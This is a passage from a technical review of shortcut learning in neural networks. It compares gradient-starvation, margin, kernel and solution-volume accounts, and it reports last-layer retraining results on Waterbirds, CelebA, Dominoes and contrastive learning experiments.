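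Puli and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result for their linear data, where a model with fewer parameters than examples can give every training example the same margin only by using the core feature alone. Both results can hold because the data differ. In the linear data, the core coordinate equals the label exactly, so squared error can reach zero through that coordinate. In the clustered data, every direction has scatter, so no linear classifier gives all examples the same margin. Squared error therefore removes the shortcut in the linear data but preserves it in the clustered data, which shows that a shortcut bias can last without cross-entropy or growing margins.

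Lim and colleagues tested their predictions on nonlinear networks. On four clusters in a plane, a two-layer ReLU network moved its boundary in favour of the larger clusters when the variance was high, but not when it was very low. A penalty on squared logits left the boundary unchanged under squared error, but under cross-entropy a strong penalty brought it close to the squared-error boundary. These results match the linear theory.

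The researchers also mapped which parts of the image each kernel direction responded to in a small convolutional ReLU network. The strongest directions responded mainly to the corner patch on digit images where that patch predicted the label, and mainly to the background on Waterbirds.

Lim and colleagues used 500 random training images to measure how closely different labellings aligned with the strongest directions of the kernel for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. A "shortcut label", which they chose by looking at the network's predictions on test images, aligned more closely than the true labels. The network's predictions also agreed more often with the shortcut label, but that follows from how they chose it. The alignment is better evidence because the choice of label did not guarantee it. Still, it is a correlation in two datasets and does not show that the strong directions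 caused the predictions. The ResNet-18 results in the main text also come from training with cross-entropy, so the main evidence for squared error in nonlinear networks is the small example with four clusters.

### Linear networks with and without a bias

Hermann and colleagues found almost no shortcut bias in linear networks, while Puli and colleagues found a severe one. Their experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

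| | Hermann's experiments | Puli's linear experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature is right for | 90% of examples | 100% of examples |
| Separate noise coordinates | None | 298 |
| Loss | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
| Compared with | The best linear classifier | The core feature alone |

The lack of noise coordinates probably matters most. Each input in Hermann's data has 100 coordinates, but all of them are combinations of two hidden numbers. A linear network can only adjust the balance between those two numbers, so it cannot memorise exceptions.

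Using LDA as the standard of comparison also favours the linear network. When the two classes are the same size, LDA weights the inputs in the same proportions as a least-squares fit. A linear network that has finished training on squared error therefore matches LDA and has a bias of zero by definition.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but the proof is weaker than it sounds. It assumes almost no scatter around the class centres, which leaves the linear kernel with a single direction. Making one feature larger then changes only the overall size of the output, which their sensitivity measure ignores, so the measure must be zero. Yet in the same calculation, the learned function multiplies each hidden number by α²μ, where α is the feature's amplification and μ is that number's class average. Doubling a feature's amplification quadruples its contribution to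 the logit, so the network would favour the amplified feature when features conflict.

Lim and colleagues criticise the same assumption for a different reason. They point out that real examples are widely scattered, and that the lasting preference for large clusters disappears from the theory when the scatter is very small.

Training Puli's linear model with squared error would help distinguish these explanations. With 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates, only the core feature can bring the error to zero, so the model should stop relying on the shortcut. If it still relied on the shortcut after full training, something other than the loss would have to be the cause.

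### The volume of solutions

Networks may also learn simple solutions because there are more of them. Many parameter settings fit the training data, and if most of them use the easy cue, picking one at random would usually produce a network that relies on it.

For example, suppose we draw both parameters of the linear model with two perfect features at random from a standard normal distribution, and keep only the pairs that classify the training examples correctly. Because the cue has size 10 and the core feature has size 1, about 94% of the pairs we keep would follow the cue when the two features disagree. This procedure uses no gradients, so a fading gradient cannot explain the preference, which comes entirely from the scale of the inputs and the distribution of the parameters.

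The evidence for real networks is less direct. Scimeca and colleagues found that solutions relying on favoured cues occupy a large share of parameter space, and untrained networks are already biased toward simple functions. Training cannot have produced this bias, which came from the architecture, particularly the activation function.

If a search without gradients favored the same features as gradient descent, fading gradients could not be necessary for the preference for simple features. They might still strengthen it, or determine how long a network takes to learn a harder feature. The volume account is also incomplete, because gradient descent starts from small parameters and follows a particular path rather than sampling solutions at random. It may therefore reach a rare solution that lies on that path.

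In the slab experiments, networks that started from a working 7-slab solution still came to use a linear feature when training continued. This is hard to explain by the large volume of linear solutions alone, because the networks already had a solution that fitted the data. The small remaining loss drove the change, which suggests that gradients push networks towards the simpler feature.

### Where the predictions differ

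The accounts overlap, and several of these effects could occur in the same network. They differ most clearly in their predictions about changes to the loss, the length of training, the exceptions or the amount of noise.

| Change | Starvation | Large margins | Kernel directions | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Bias needs a gradient that fades as the fit improves | Bias needs a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy | Bias occurs under squared error too | Little effect |
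| Longer training | Core feature gains slowly | Reliance approaches a fixed limit | Reliance settles at unequal weights | No clear prediction |
| More weight on exceptions | Stronger signal until the network memorises them | No effect on the end point | Lasting gain for the exceptions' direction | Little effect |
| More noise coordinates | Earlier memorising, so less signal | More reliance on an imperfect shortcut | No effect with unlimited data | More solutions that memorise |

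The nonlinear networks studied by Hermann and colleagues had a shortcut bias under squared error, as did the ReLU networks trained on four clusters. These results are evidence against margins as the only cause, but they do not rule out starvation, because the gradient of squared error also shrinks as the output approaches the label. A further test would use a loss that falls more slowly than cross-entropy at large margins, such as 1/(1 + mᴷ) for a margin m and some positive K. Puli and colleagues note that training with such a loss does not lead to the maximum-margin classifier, but they leave open whether shortcuts would persist.

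In these experiments, the effect of longer training depended on whether the network could memorise examples. The networks trained by Qiu and colleagues saw fresh examples throughout, and they learned the core feature late but perfectly. Starvation explains the delay, while the margin account explains why they eventually learned the feature: without a fixed set of exceptions to memorise, only the core feature could classify everything correctly. In the linear experiment, the model trained on the same 1,000 examples in every pass and still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes.

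Reweighting the exceptions distinguishes the accounts more clearly. The maximum-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set, but not on their weights in the loss. According to Puli and colleagues, reweighting therefore eventually leads to the same classifier, while discarding ordinary examples can lead to a different one. In the kernel account, giving the exceptions more weight has the same effect as enlarging their cluster, so the benefit should last.

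In the linear experiments, test accuracy fell from 100% with 200 noise coordinates to below 40% with 300. By the approximation used above, the shortcut and noise can just separate 1,000 examples with 300 noise coordinates, but not with 200. This fits any account in which memorising the exceptions removes the need for the core feature. Memorisation cannot explain the MNIST-CIFAR results, because the digit had no exceptions in training for the networks to memorise.

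On the CelebA photographs, Puli and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 percentage points. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 for both exceptions and other examples, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.7. They conclude that the large learning rate and weight decay kept the margins from growing. But at that margin, each example also keeps a weight of about 0.33 in the gradient, two-thirds of its starting value, so starvation would be mild too, and the result supports both accounts equally.

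On texture images, by contrast, networks still relied on low frequencies when Şirin and colleagues changed the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. So did four architectures with between 2.5 and 25.6 million parameters. An explanation based on the data or the kernel accounts for this more easily than one based on how far margins grow. But Şirin and colleagues did not measure margins, so their settings may never have kept margins as small as in the best CelebA run.

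## Whether harder features are unlearned or only unused

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature but given it too little weight. To find out, researchers examine the network's representation, the list of numbers its last hidden layer computes for each input. If a linear classifier can predict the core feature from those numbers, the network represents the feature, even if its answers don't use it.

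### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this test into a method called last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the standard way, discard its last layer, and freeze the rest. They then fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label, usually validation images with equal numbers from every group. They use logistic regression with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets, and average the results.

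The new layer can only combine numbers that the frozen network already computes, so if it classifies new exception examples correctly, those numbers must carry information about the core feature. The small balanced set could hardly have taught the feature by itself, since training all layers of a Waterbirds network from scratch on that set gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 93.1% for retraining only the last layer.

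The information used in a successful refit may come from standard training, from earlier training on other images, or from random initial weights that happen to preserve it. Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 study ranks features by ease, which presupposes that untrained networks allow some decoding. Decoding is therefore evidence of learning only when it is more accurate than decoding from a network that was not trained on the core feature. The same study found that trained networks failed to represent some predictive features in certain artificial datasets.

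### Digits joined to harder images

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random initial weights on Dominoes images, which place a digit 0 or 1 above a harder image. The harder image shows a coat or dress, a 7 or 9, or a car or truck, depending on the version of the data. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three versions. Yet a refitted last layer could tell coats from dresses, and 7s from 9s, with high accuracy. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, the refit came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the harder halves alone on all three versions.

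The researchers also checked how much of this required training on the harder halves. They trained networks on the digits 0 and 1 alone, then fitted a new last layer for the harder task. Accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks, compared with 50% for guessing. When the digit perfectly predicted the label, networks trained on both halves did about as well as these on the clothes and vehicles, and clearly better only on 7s and 9s (99% against 92%).

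When the cue had no exceptions, most of the decodable information did not depend on the network having learned the harder feature. The network did learn that feature when the cue failed in one image out of a hundred.

The figures for each correlation strength come from a version of Colored MNIST with five classes. Each class is a pair of digits with its own usual colour, and the digit always determines the label.

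| Colour agrees with the label | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | After refitting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 94.5% | – |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Networks with a worst-group accuracy of zero still encoded much information about the digits. But the refitted accuracy also fell as exceptions became rarer, as gradient starvation would predict if a reliable colour weakens the learning of shape. The refitted accuracy of 77.3% in the last row is hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison. A linear classifier on raw MNIST pixels gets roughly nine digits in ten right, so the network may reach 77.3% simply by preserving information that was already in the image.

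### Birds and backgrounds

On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues tested the same networks on the original composite images and on images of the birds against a plain grey background. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. The table gives their worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Tested on original images | Tested on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
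| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had seen no exceptions in training. Its worst-group accuracy on the original images was only 38.4%, but with the background removed it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained only on images without backgrounds. Results were similar for the reverse task, in which the network classified the background and the bird served as the shortcut, with 36.1% worst-group accuracy on the original images and 92.7% accuracy with the bird removed.

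In the experiments, the logit for a complete image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background can outweigh a bird that the network has recognised correctly.

The network in the last row was trained on birds against grey, so it could not learn which background goes with which bird, yet it reached only 75.2% on the original images. Some errors on composite images that are usually attributed to the shortcut may therefore occur because a network never learned to ignore busy backgrounds.

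In the main benchmark experiments, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. For networks whose training data contained no exceptions, refitting with the withheld exceptions raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

On CelebA, refitting on exceptions that the network had already trained on gave only 80.7%. A likely reason is that the network had memorised those images. If it identifies them by accidental details, the new layer can classify them without giving more weight to the core feature.

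### The contribution of pretraining

Because these networks started from ImageNet weights, they could have recognised birds before seeing any Waterbirds image. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to an ImageNet network, worst-group accuracy was 88.7%. When they trained the whole network from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% before they refitted the last layer and 53.9% after, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

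In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds had an even smaller effect on a larger pretrained network, ConvNeXt Large. Refitted accuracy was 94% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. They concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining. Its high refitted scores mainly show that the shortcut did not erase features the network had already learned in pretraining.

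CelebA provides better evidence than Waterbirds that standard training can learn a core feature alongside a shortcut. ImageNet features alone gave 73.1% on CelebA, while a network trained from random weights rose from 39.8% to 85.0% after refitting. CelebA has about 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds, which may explain the difference. Izmailov and colleagues also found that training on the task improved the representation for every network they tried on CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays.

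### Where the gains of group-robust training lie

Group-robust methods train the whole network to do well on the groups where it performs worst. The one with the best-known results, Group DRO, minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. If a shortcut normally keeps a network from learning the core feature, such a method should produce a better representation than standard training. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained both ways.

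| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Refitting the last layer of both models erased Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over standard training. Across four image tasks and two text tasks, no group-robust method tested beat standard training by more than one or two points after both were refitted. The gain from these methods therefore came almost entirely from the last layer.

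Varying the strength of weight decay produced the same separation. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it. Weight decay reduced the last layer's reliance on the shortcut without improving the representation. Longer training often lowered the accuracy of the group-robust networks but did little harm to their accuracy after refitting, so the core feature was still available but the last layer gave it less weight.

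These comparisons used pretrained networks, so the representations may be equally good partly because they had the same starting point. Group-robust training added little to the features these networks already had, but the comparisons are weaker evidence on whether it would help a network that had to learn the core feature from scratch.

### When the core feature is noisier than the shortcut

Standard training can also make a representation worse. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied this in a network with two linear layers trained on squared error, whose hidden layer is narrower than the input. In their data, the core feature predicts the label up to a random error of variance c. During training, the shortcut equals the label plus a random error of variance s, but at test time only the random error remains. The solution that minimises the training loss gives the core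 feature a share of

α = s / (c + s)

and the shortcut the remaining 1 − α. If the core feature has more noise than the shortcut, the network therefore relies mainly on the shortcut, even with unlimited data.

If the hidden layer has a single unit, its output is a fixed mixture of the two features, and refitting the last layer can only scale that mixture up or down. Scaling it up to recover the core feature also amplifies the shortcut's noise. The table gives the mean squared error for two cases in which the core feature's signal has variance 1.

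| Core noise c | Shortcut noise s | Core share α | Error after refitting | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.79 | 0.90 |

A constant prediction of zero would have an error of 1.90 in the second case, so refitting recovers almost nothing.

Ye and colleagues varied the noise in Dominoes images, using a pretrained network. Training on the task improved refitted accuracy when the core feature had less noise than the shortcut, but made the representation worse than the pretrained one when the core feature had more. Waterbirds is an example of the first case, because the bird is more reliable than the background, and the original Colored MNIST is an example of the second, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Ye and colleagues propose extracting and freezing some features without using the labels,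 then training the rest on the labels.

The theory depends on a narrow hidden layer. If that layer had as many independent units as the input has coordinates, refitting the last layer could undo any mixture. Hidden layers in real networks often have thousands of units, but far fewer than an image has pixels.

### Shortcuts that remain after refitting

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for mixed features in photographs of skin lesions. The task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. In training, 46% of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do. To test malignant lesions with patches, they had to paste the patches into photographs.

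| Group | Standard training | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Refitting raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch by 21 points but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without one by 17 points. Part of this change may come from class balance rather than the patches. Only 12% of the training images are malignant, so standard training favours the benign label, and refitting on balanced classes corrects that. Before refitting, pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion barely changed accuracy, which would be surprising if the network had relied heavily on patches.

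After refitting, images of both classes were easier to classify with a patch than without, possibly because the new layer could have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. In the refitting set, the patches on malignant images were all pasted in, while those on benign images were real.

Le and colleagues mapped where in the image individual units were active. Some units responded only to the lesion, and others mainly to patches or image edges. Refitting removed the second group, but it kept some units that responded to the lesion when no patch was present and to the patch when there was one. A linear map can change the weight of such a unit but cannot separate its two responses. The researchers caution that the activation maps may be inaccurate.

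### Two groups of units

The parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues show how a cue and a core feature can both develop within one network. The two features use separate input bits, so each hidden unit's weights show which feature it responds to. Early in training, some units acquired large weights on the cue's bits, and most of them kept those weights. The core feature developed later, in units that had not specialised in the cue. Qiu and colleagues also refitted the last layer at regular intervals during training. Refitting helped most early on, when the networks already partly represented the core feature but their answers still followed the cue.

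They compared the average size of the last-layer weights on the two groups of units.

| Last layer | Weight on core units | Weight on cue units |
|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 |
| Refitted on the original biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 |

In these networks, refitting worked by almost disconnecting the units that represent the cue. Even refitting on the biased data made the networks rely more on the core feature relative to the cue, because by then the core feature was the better predictor.

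The network retained a reliable cue after learning the core feature. Under the loss formula that Qiu and colleagues use, the best margin from a cue that is right 90% of the time falls only from 2.2 to about 1.1 once the core feature supplies a large margin. The representation of a cue that was right only about 60% of the time faded during training.

The evidence for separate groups is weaker in image networks. On Waterbirds, a last layer refitted to predict the bird used 135 units, one refitted to predict the background used 72, and the two shared 6. On CelebA the corresponding numbers were 149, 134 and 12. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 5 units on Waterbirds and about 10 on CelebA. The overlaps are small because the refits used few units, so they don't show that training had kept the features apart.

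Networks do not always learn the cue before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues tested staircase functions, which combine products of one, two, three and more input bits, so that learning the short products helps with the longer ones. On these functions, networks learned the cue and the core feature at the same time. In the parity experiments, when the researchers replaced fresh examples with a fixed set of 20,000, many runs ended with answers that had little correlation with the core feature. When data are limited, a network that is slow to learn the core feature can therefore fail to learn it at all.

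### Shortcut saturation

In a recent experiment, a more reliable shortcut made a network more likely to learn the core feature under some conditions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) trained small Transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the 16,384 training examples. The test contained only examples where the two disagreed, and a run counted as successful if the network ever classified all 2,048 of them correctly during 15,000 passes through the training data.

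The networks had one or two layers, each with one or two attention heads. An attention head selects which positions in the sequence to read from. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

| Shortcut is right for | One layer, one head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 16 | 23 |

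When the shortcut was 90% reliable, the two-layer networks first followed it and got nearly every exception wrong. Many then recovered, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000. The one-layer networks almost never recovered. Lack of capacity alone cannot explain this, because the smallest network solved the task in a third of its runs when the shortcut carried no information.

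Chou and Hoang attribute the recovery to shortcut saturation, the stage at which the network fits the shortcut so well that exceptions dominate the gradient. In their account, this gives a large enough network the gradient signal it needs to learn the true rule. At the end of training with a 90% reliable shortcut, the gradient from exceptions was on average 16.8 times as large as that from other examples in networks with two layers and two heads, and 8.8 times as large in networks with one layer and one head.

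These ratios are weak evidence for the explanation. If a network relies only on a 90% reliable shortcut at its best margin, each exception weighs nine times as much in the gradient as each example that fits the shortcut. The fitting examples are nine times as numerous, so the two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel. If the reported gradients are averages over each group, this balance predicts ratios of 1, 2.3 and 9 at the three levels of reliability, close to the 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8 found in the smallest networks. A network stuck on the 90% reliable shortcut would therefore be expected to have a ratio near 9. The larger ratio in two-layer networks comes from the end of training, when most had already succeeded, and may be a result of learning the rule. The researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

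Another explanation is that networks learn part of the core task by learning the shortcut. The shortcut requires a network to learn whether one number is odd or even, and the core task, finding the parity of the sum, requires this for all five. When the shortcut is right only half the time, learning the parity of a single number does not help the network predict the label. Measurements inside the two-layer networks fit this explanation. When attention to the largest number peaked, the correlation between the heads' output and the parity of the number they read was already 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.87.

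This would also explain why the result appears to contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding that more reliable cues delay learning of the core feature. Their cue and core feature used separate bits, so learning one did not help the network learn the other.

Chou and Hoang found the same pattern when the shortcut was the first number, and when the label was the remainder of the sum after division by three. For that label, a shortcut based on the first number is right a third of the time by chance. Networks with two layers and two heads succeeded in 0% of runs when the shortcut was right that often, but in 93% when it was right for 15% of examples and in 90% when it was right for half. A second layer did not always help. On a harder variant, in which the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, a one-layer network succeeded in half its runs, more than any two-layer network.

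With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 networks with two layers and two heads classified every exception correctly at some point, but 15 of those networks later went back to using the shortcut.

### Perfect cues and complete invariance

In the slab experiments by Shah and colleagues, shuffling every complex feature left the logits unchanged. This is compatible with successful decoding, because logits depend only on what the last layer uses. The MNIST-CIFAR results are easier to compare, since both groups trained networks on those images from random weights. When the digit perfectly predicted the label, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode cars and trucks little better than from a network never trained on them, so the photographs in that dataset were largely unlearned as well as unused.

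Making the digit wrong in 1% of the training images, roughly 80 of about 8,000, was enough for the network to learn the difference between cars and trucks. In the slab experiment with a noisy linear feature, networks did not learn to use the 7-slabs despite about 2,000 misclassified examples. The results may differ because photographs are easier to learn than 7-slabs, or harder to memorise than lists of 50 numbers.

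The linear feature may have prevented the slab networks from learning the slabs, or only from using them. To find out which, one could refit the last layer of these networks on data without the linear feature and compare the results with those from untrained networks of the same size, refitted the same way.

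## Failures of robustness and generalization

When an easy cue stops working, the harm depends on whether the network has also learned the core feature. The table gives accuracy on a two-label task where the cue is right for 95% of training examples and the network follows the cue whenever it is present. It compares a network that has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight with one that has not learned it at all.

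| Cue in the test data | Core feature learned but outweighed | Core feature not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Right for 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |
| Right for 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Missing | Up to 100% | 50% |

The columns differ only in the last row. Reversing a cue therefore measures how much the network relies on it, while removing the cue shows what else the network can do.

### Reversed and missing cues

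*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests of image networks on artificial images and on CIFAR-10 photographs with added textures. If the texture was a reliable cue early in training, networks did well on test images where it matched the class, but often failed when it matched the wrong class or was suppressed. Networks that had seen a less reliable texture did better on images where the texture and class conflicted. Degrading the training images did not help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

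In other cases, removing the cue restores normal performance. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to rate the quality of photographs. Some models trained with a cue that predicted the average human rating, while control models trained with the same cue assigned independently of the rating. When the cue was reversed at test time, every model from the first group did worse than its control. Two of the cues, the letter A or B and a repeated sentence, had nothing to do with quality. Without these cues, the models did as well as their controls, so they had kept their ability to judge the photographs even though the cue had outweighed it.

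In the experiments above, the researchers planted the cue, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, tested a habit that language models acquire from ordinary text, doing multiplication before addition. They took 472 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and had another language model rewrite them with a changed rule. If addition comes first, for instance, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rewards for correct final answers, solved 79.2% of the original problems and 43.6% of the rewritten ones. Llama-3-8B fell from 46.4% to 22.0%. The models often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated with the old one.

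A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with feedback on each step fell only from 81.1% to 73.4% on the rewritten problems, so the problems were not simply much harder. The larger drop in the other models is good evidence that they relied on a habit. It is weaker evidence that they preferred simplicity, since the two rules are equally simple and differ only in how familiar they are.

### Small changes to the input

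A network that relies on one feature can also fail when an input changes only slightly. Suppose an input has d coordinates, and each of them equals a when the label is +1 and −a when the label is −1. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has its boundary at x₁ = 0, so every example lies at a distance a from it. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates has its boundary where the sum is zero, and the distance from an example to that boundary is

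(d · a)/√d = a · √d

The shortest route across it changes all d coordinates by a, for a total distance of √(d · a²). The table shows the two input margins for a = 0.1.

| Number of coordinates | Input margin using one | Input margin using all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The input's length also grows as a · √d. For the classifier that uses one coordinate, the change needed to reverse an answer is therefore 14% of that length with 50 coordinates and 1% with 10,000.

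*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* applies the same reasoning to the slab data. A classifier could average the predictions of a linear rule for the linear feature and a piecewise rule for each 5-slab. Reversing its prediction would require perturbing a fixed fraction of the coordinates, so its input margin would be of order √d. The trained networks used only the linear feature, so their input margin does not grow with d.

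To confirm this, Shah and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that lower accuracy when added to every input. The perturbations were almost entirely on the simple feature: 99.6% on the linear coordinate when it was paired with 5-slabs, 99.9% on the 5-slab when it was paired with 7-slabs, and 99.3% on the digit's pixels in MNIST-CIFAR images. On the slab data, the perturbations for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were almost the same, which explains why a perturbation that works against one network also works against another.

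These percentages add little to the shuffling tests beyond showing how small an effective attack can be. If a network's output does not depend on a coordinate, changing that coordinate cannot reverse an answer, so an efficient attack has to target the simple feature. The term "universal" may be misleading, because with a single threshold, one fixed shift can push only one of the two classes across the boundary, so accuracy falls only to about 50%.

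Reliance on the simplest feature may also make ordinary image classifiers vulnerable, but this is much less certain. Shah and colleagues offer it as a conjecture, alongside earlier explanations such as too little training data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and the nearly linear behaviour of trained networks. One point in its favour is that it explains why image classifiers can change their answer after a tiny alteration to an image, yet keep it after an alteration that changes the true class. A network that uses one feature and ignores the rest would do both.

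### Confidence that ignores contrary evidence

If two features usually agree, a classifier should be less confident when they conflict. Suppose each is right for 95% of examples and their errors are independent. When both indicate the same label, the odds in its favour are (0.95/0.05)², or 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. When they disagree, each label has a probability of 50%. A classifier that uses only one of the features assigns its predicted label 95% in both cases.

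Comparing average confidence with average accuracy would not reveal this problem, because both are 95% over all examples. The classifier's confidence is slightly too low on the 90.5% of examples where the features agree and far too high on the rest. If conflicts become more common after training, average confidence will exceed average accuracy.

The slab and MNIST-CIFAR networks behaved like the classifier with one feature, since shuffling the complex features left the distribution of their logits essentially unchanged. In MNIST-CIFAR, shuffling gives about half of the images a photograph that contradicts the digit, so the result directly shows that the network remains just as confident when the two conflict. In the slab data, shuffling makes about half of the 49 complex features in each example conflict with the linear one, and almost never all 49. But a network that does not respond to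 any of these random mixtures is unlikely to respond when all 49 conflict.

Shah and colleagues conclude that methods that detect unfamiliar data by looking for unusual logits or probabilities would miss any change confined to features the network ignores. They also suggest that reliance on a single feature contributes to the overconfidence others have measured in ordinary networks, but they did not test this on ordinary data. In the datasets used for these logit comparisons, all the features of a training example indicated the same label, so training included no conflicts that could have taught the networks to lower their confidence.

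### Feature suppression without labels

Easy features can also crowd out others when a network trains without labels. In contrastive learning, the training procedure makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, its embedding, and learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and different images dissimilar ones. Let s₊ be the similarity between the copies, on a scale from −1 to 1, and s₁, s₂ and so on the similarities to other images. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

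loss = −log [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + …)]

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the most similar images count. This is cross-entropy for the task of picking out the matching copy. Any property that the copies share and other images lack will help, whether or not it is useful for later tasks.

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the second. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to see how well the network represented each digit. The table gives the accuracy for the small digit.

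| Size of the other digit | Supervised training | Contrastive, τ = 0.05 | Contrastive, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% | 16.5% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 16.5% |

This is stronger evidence of an unlearned feature than most experiments with labels provide, because it measures what can be decoded from the network rather than the answers the network gives, and compares the result with an untrained network. At τ = 0.2, the trained network had learned almost nothing about the small digit, while decoding accuracy for the large digit stayed at 99%.

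In a second test, Chen and colleagues added random bits to each image as extra channels, identical in both copies of the image. A few bits were enough to ruin the representation of the image. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, each image shares its bits with only about one other on average, and the bits alone nearly identify the matching copy. The same bits did little harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its whole input and so cannot leave most of it out of the representation.

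The gradient fading that occurs in a classifier cannot fully explain these results. Similarity is at most 1, so at τ = 0.2 a perfectly matched copy among 1,023 unrelated images gets a probability of only exp(5)/(exp(5) + 1,023), or about 13%. The network never assigns the match a high probability, so the loss stays well above zero.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, found that the contrastive loss itself can explain why networks ignore some features. With unlimited comparison images, the loss is lowest when copies of the same image have the same embedding and the embeddings of different images spread evenly over a sphere. If a feature's values are already spread this evenly, a network can reach the minimum using that feature alone. Under this assumption, the researchers proved that for any feature, some network that represents it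 and some network that discards it both reach the lowest possible loss.

A lower loss can come with a worse representation. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, among seven networks trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss represented the digits better but the objects worse. On the first dataset, comparing each image with more similar ones made the task harder, which improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

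Good and bad solutions can have equal loss, so something else must determine which one training reaches. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied the solution with the smallest parameters in linear models trained with a related loss. When the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, this solution keeps roughly those with the largest variance. A feature that defines the class is lost if irrelevant features vary more, even though other solutions with the same loss retain it. A second theorem shows that the class feature is lost at any embedding size if each image has its own irrelevant detail, such as a distinctive background, and the alterations disturb the class feature more than that detail.

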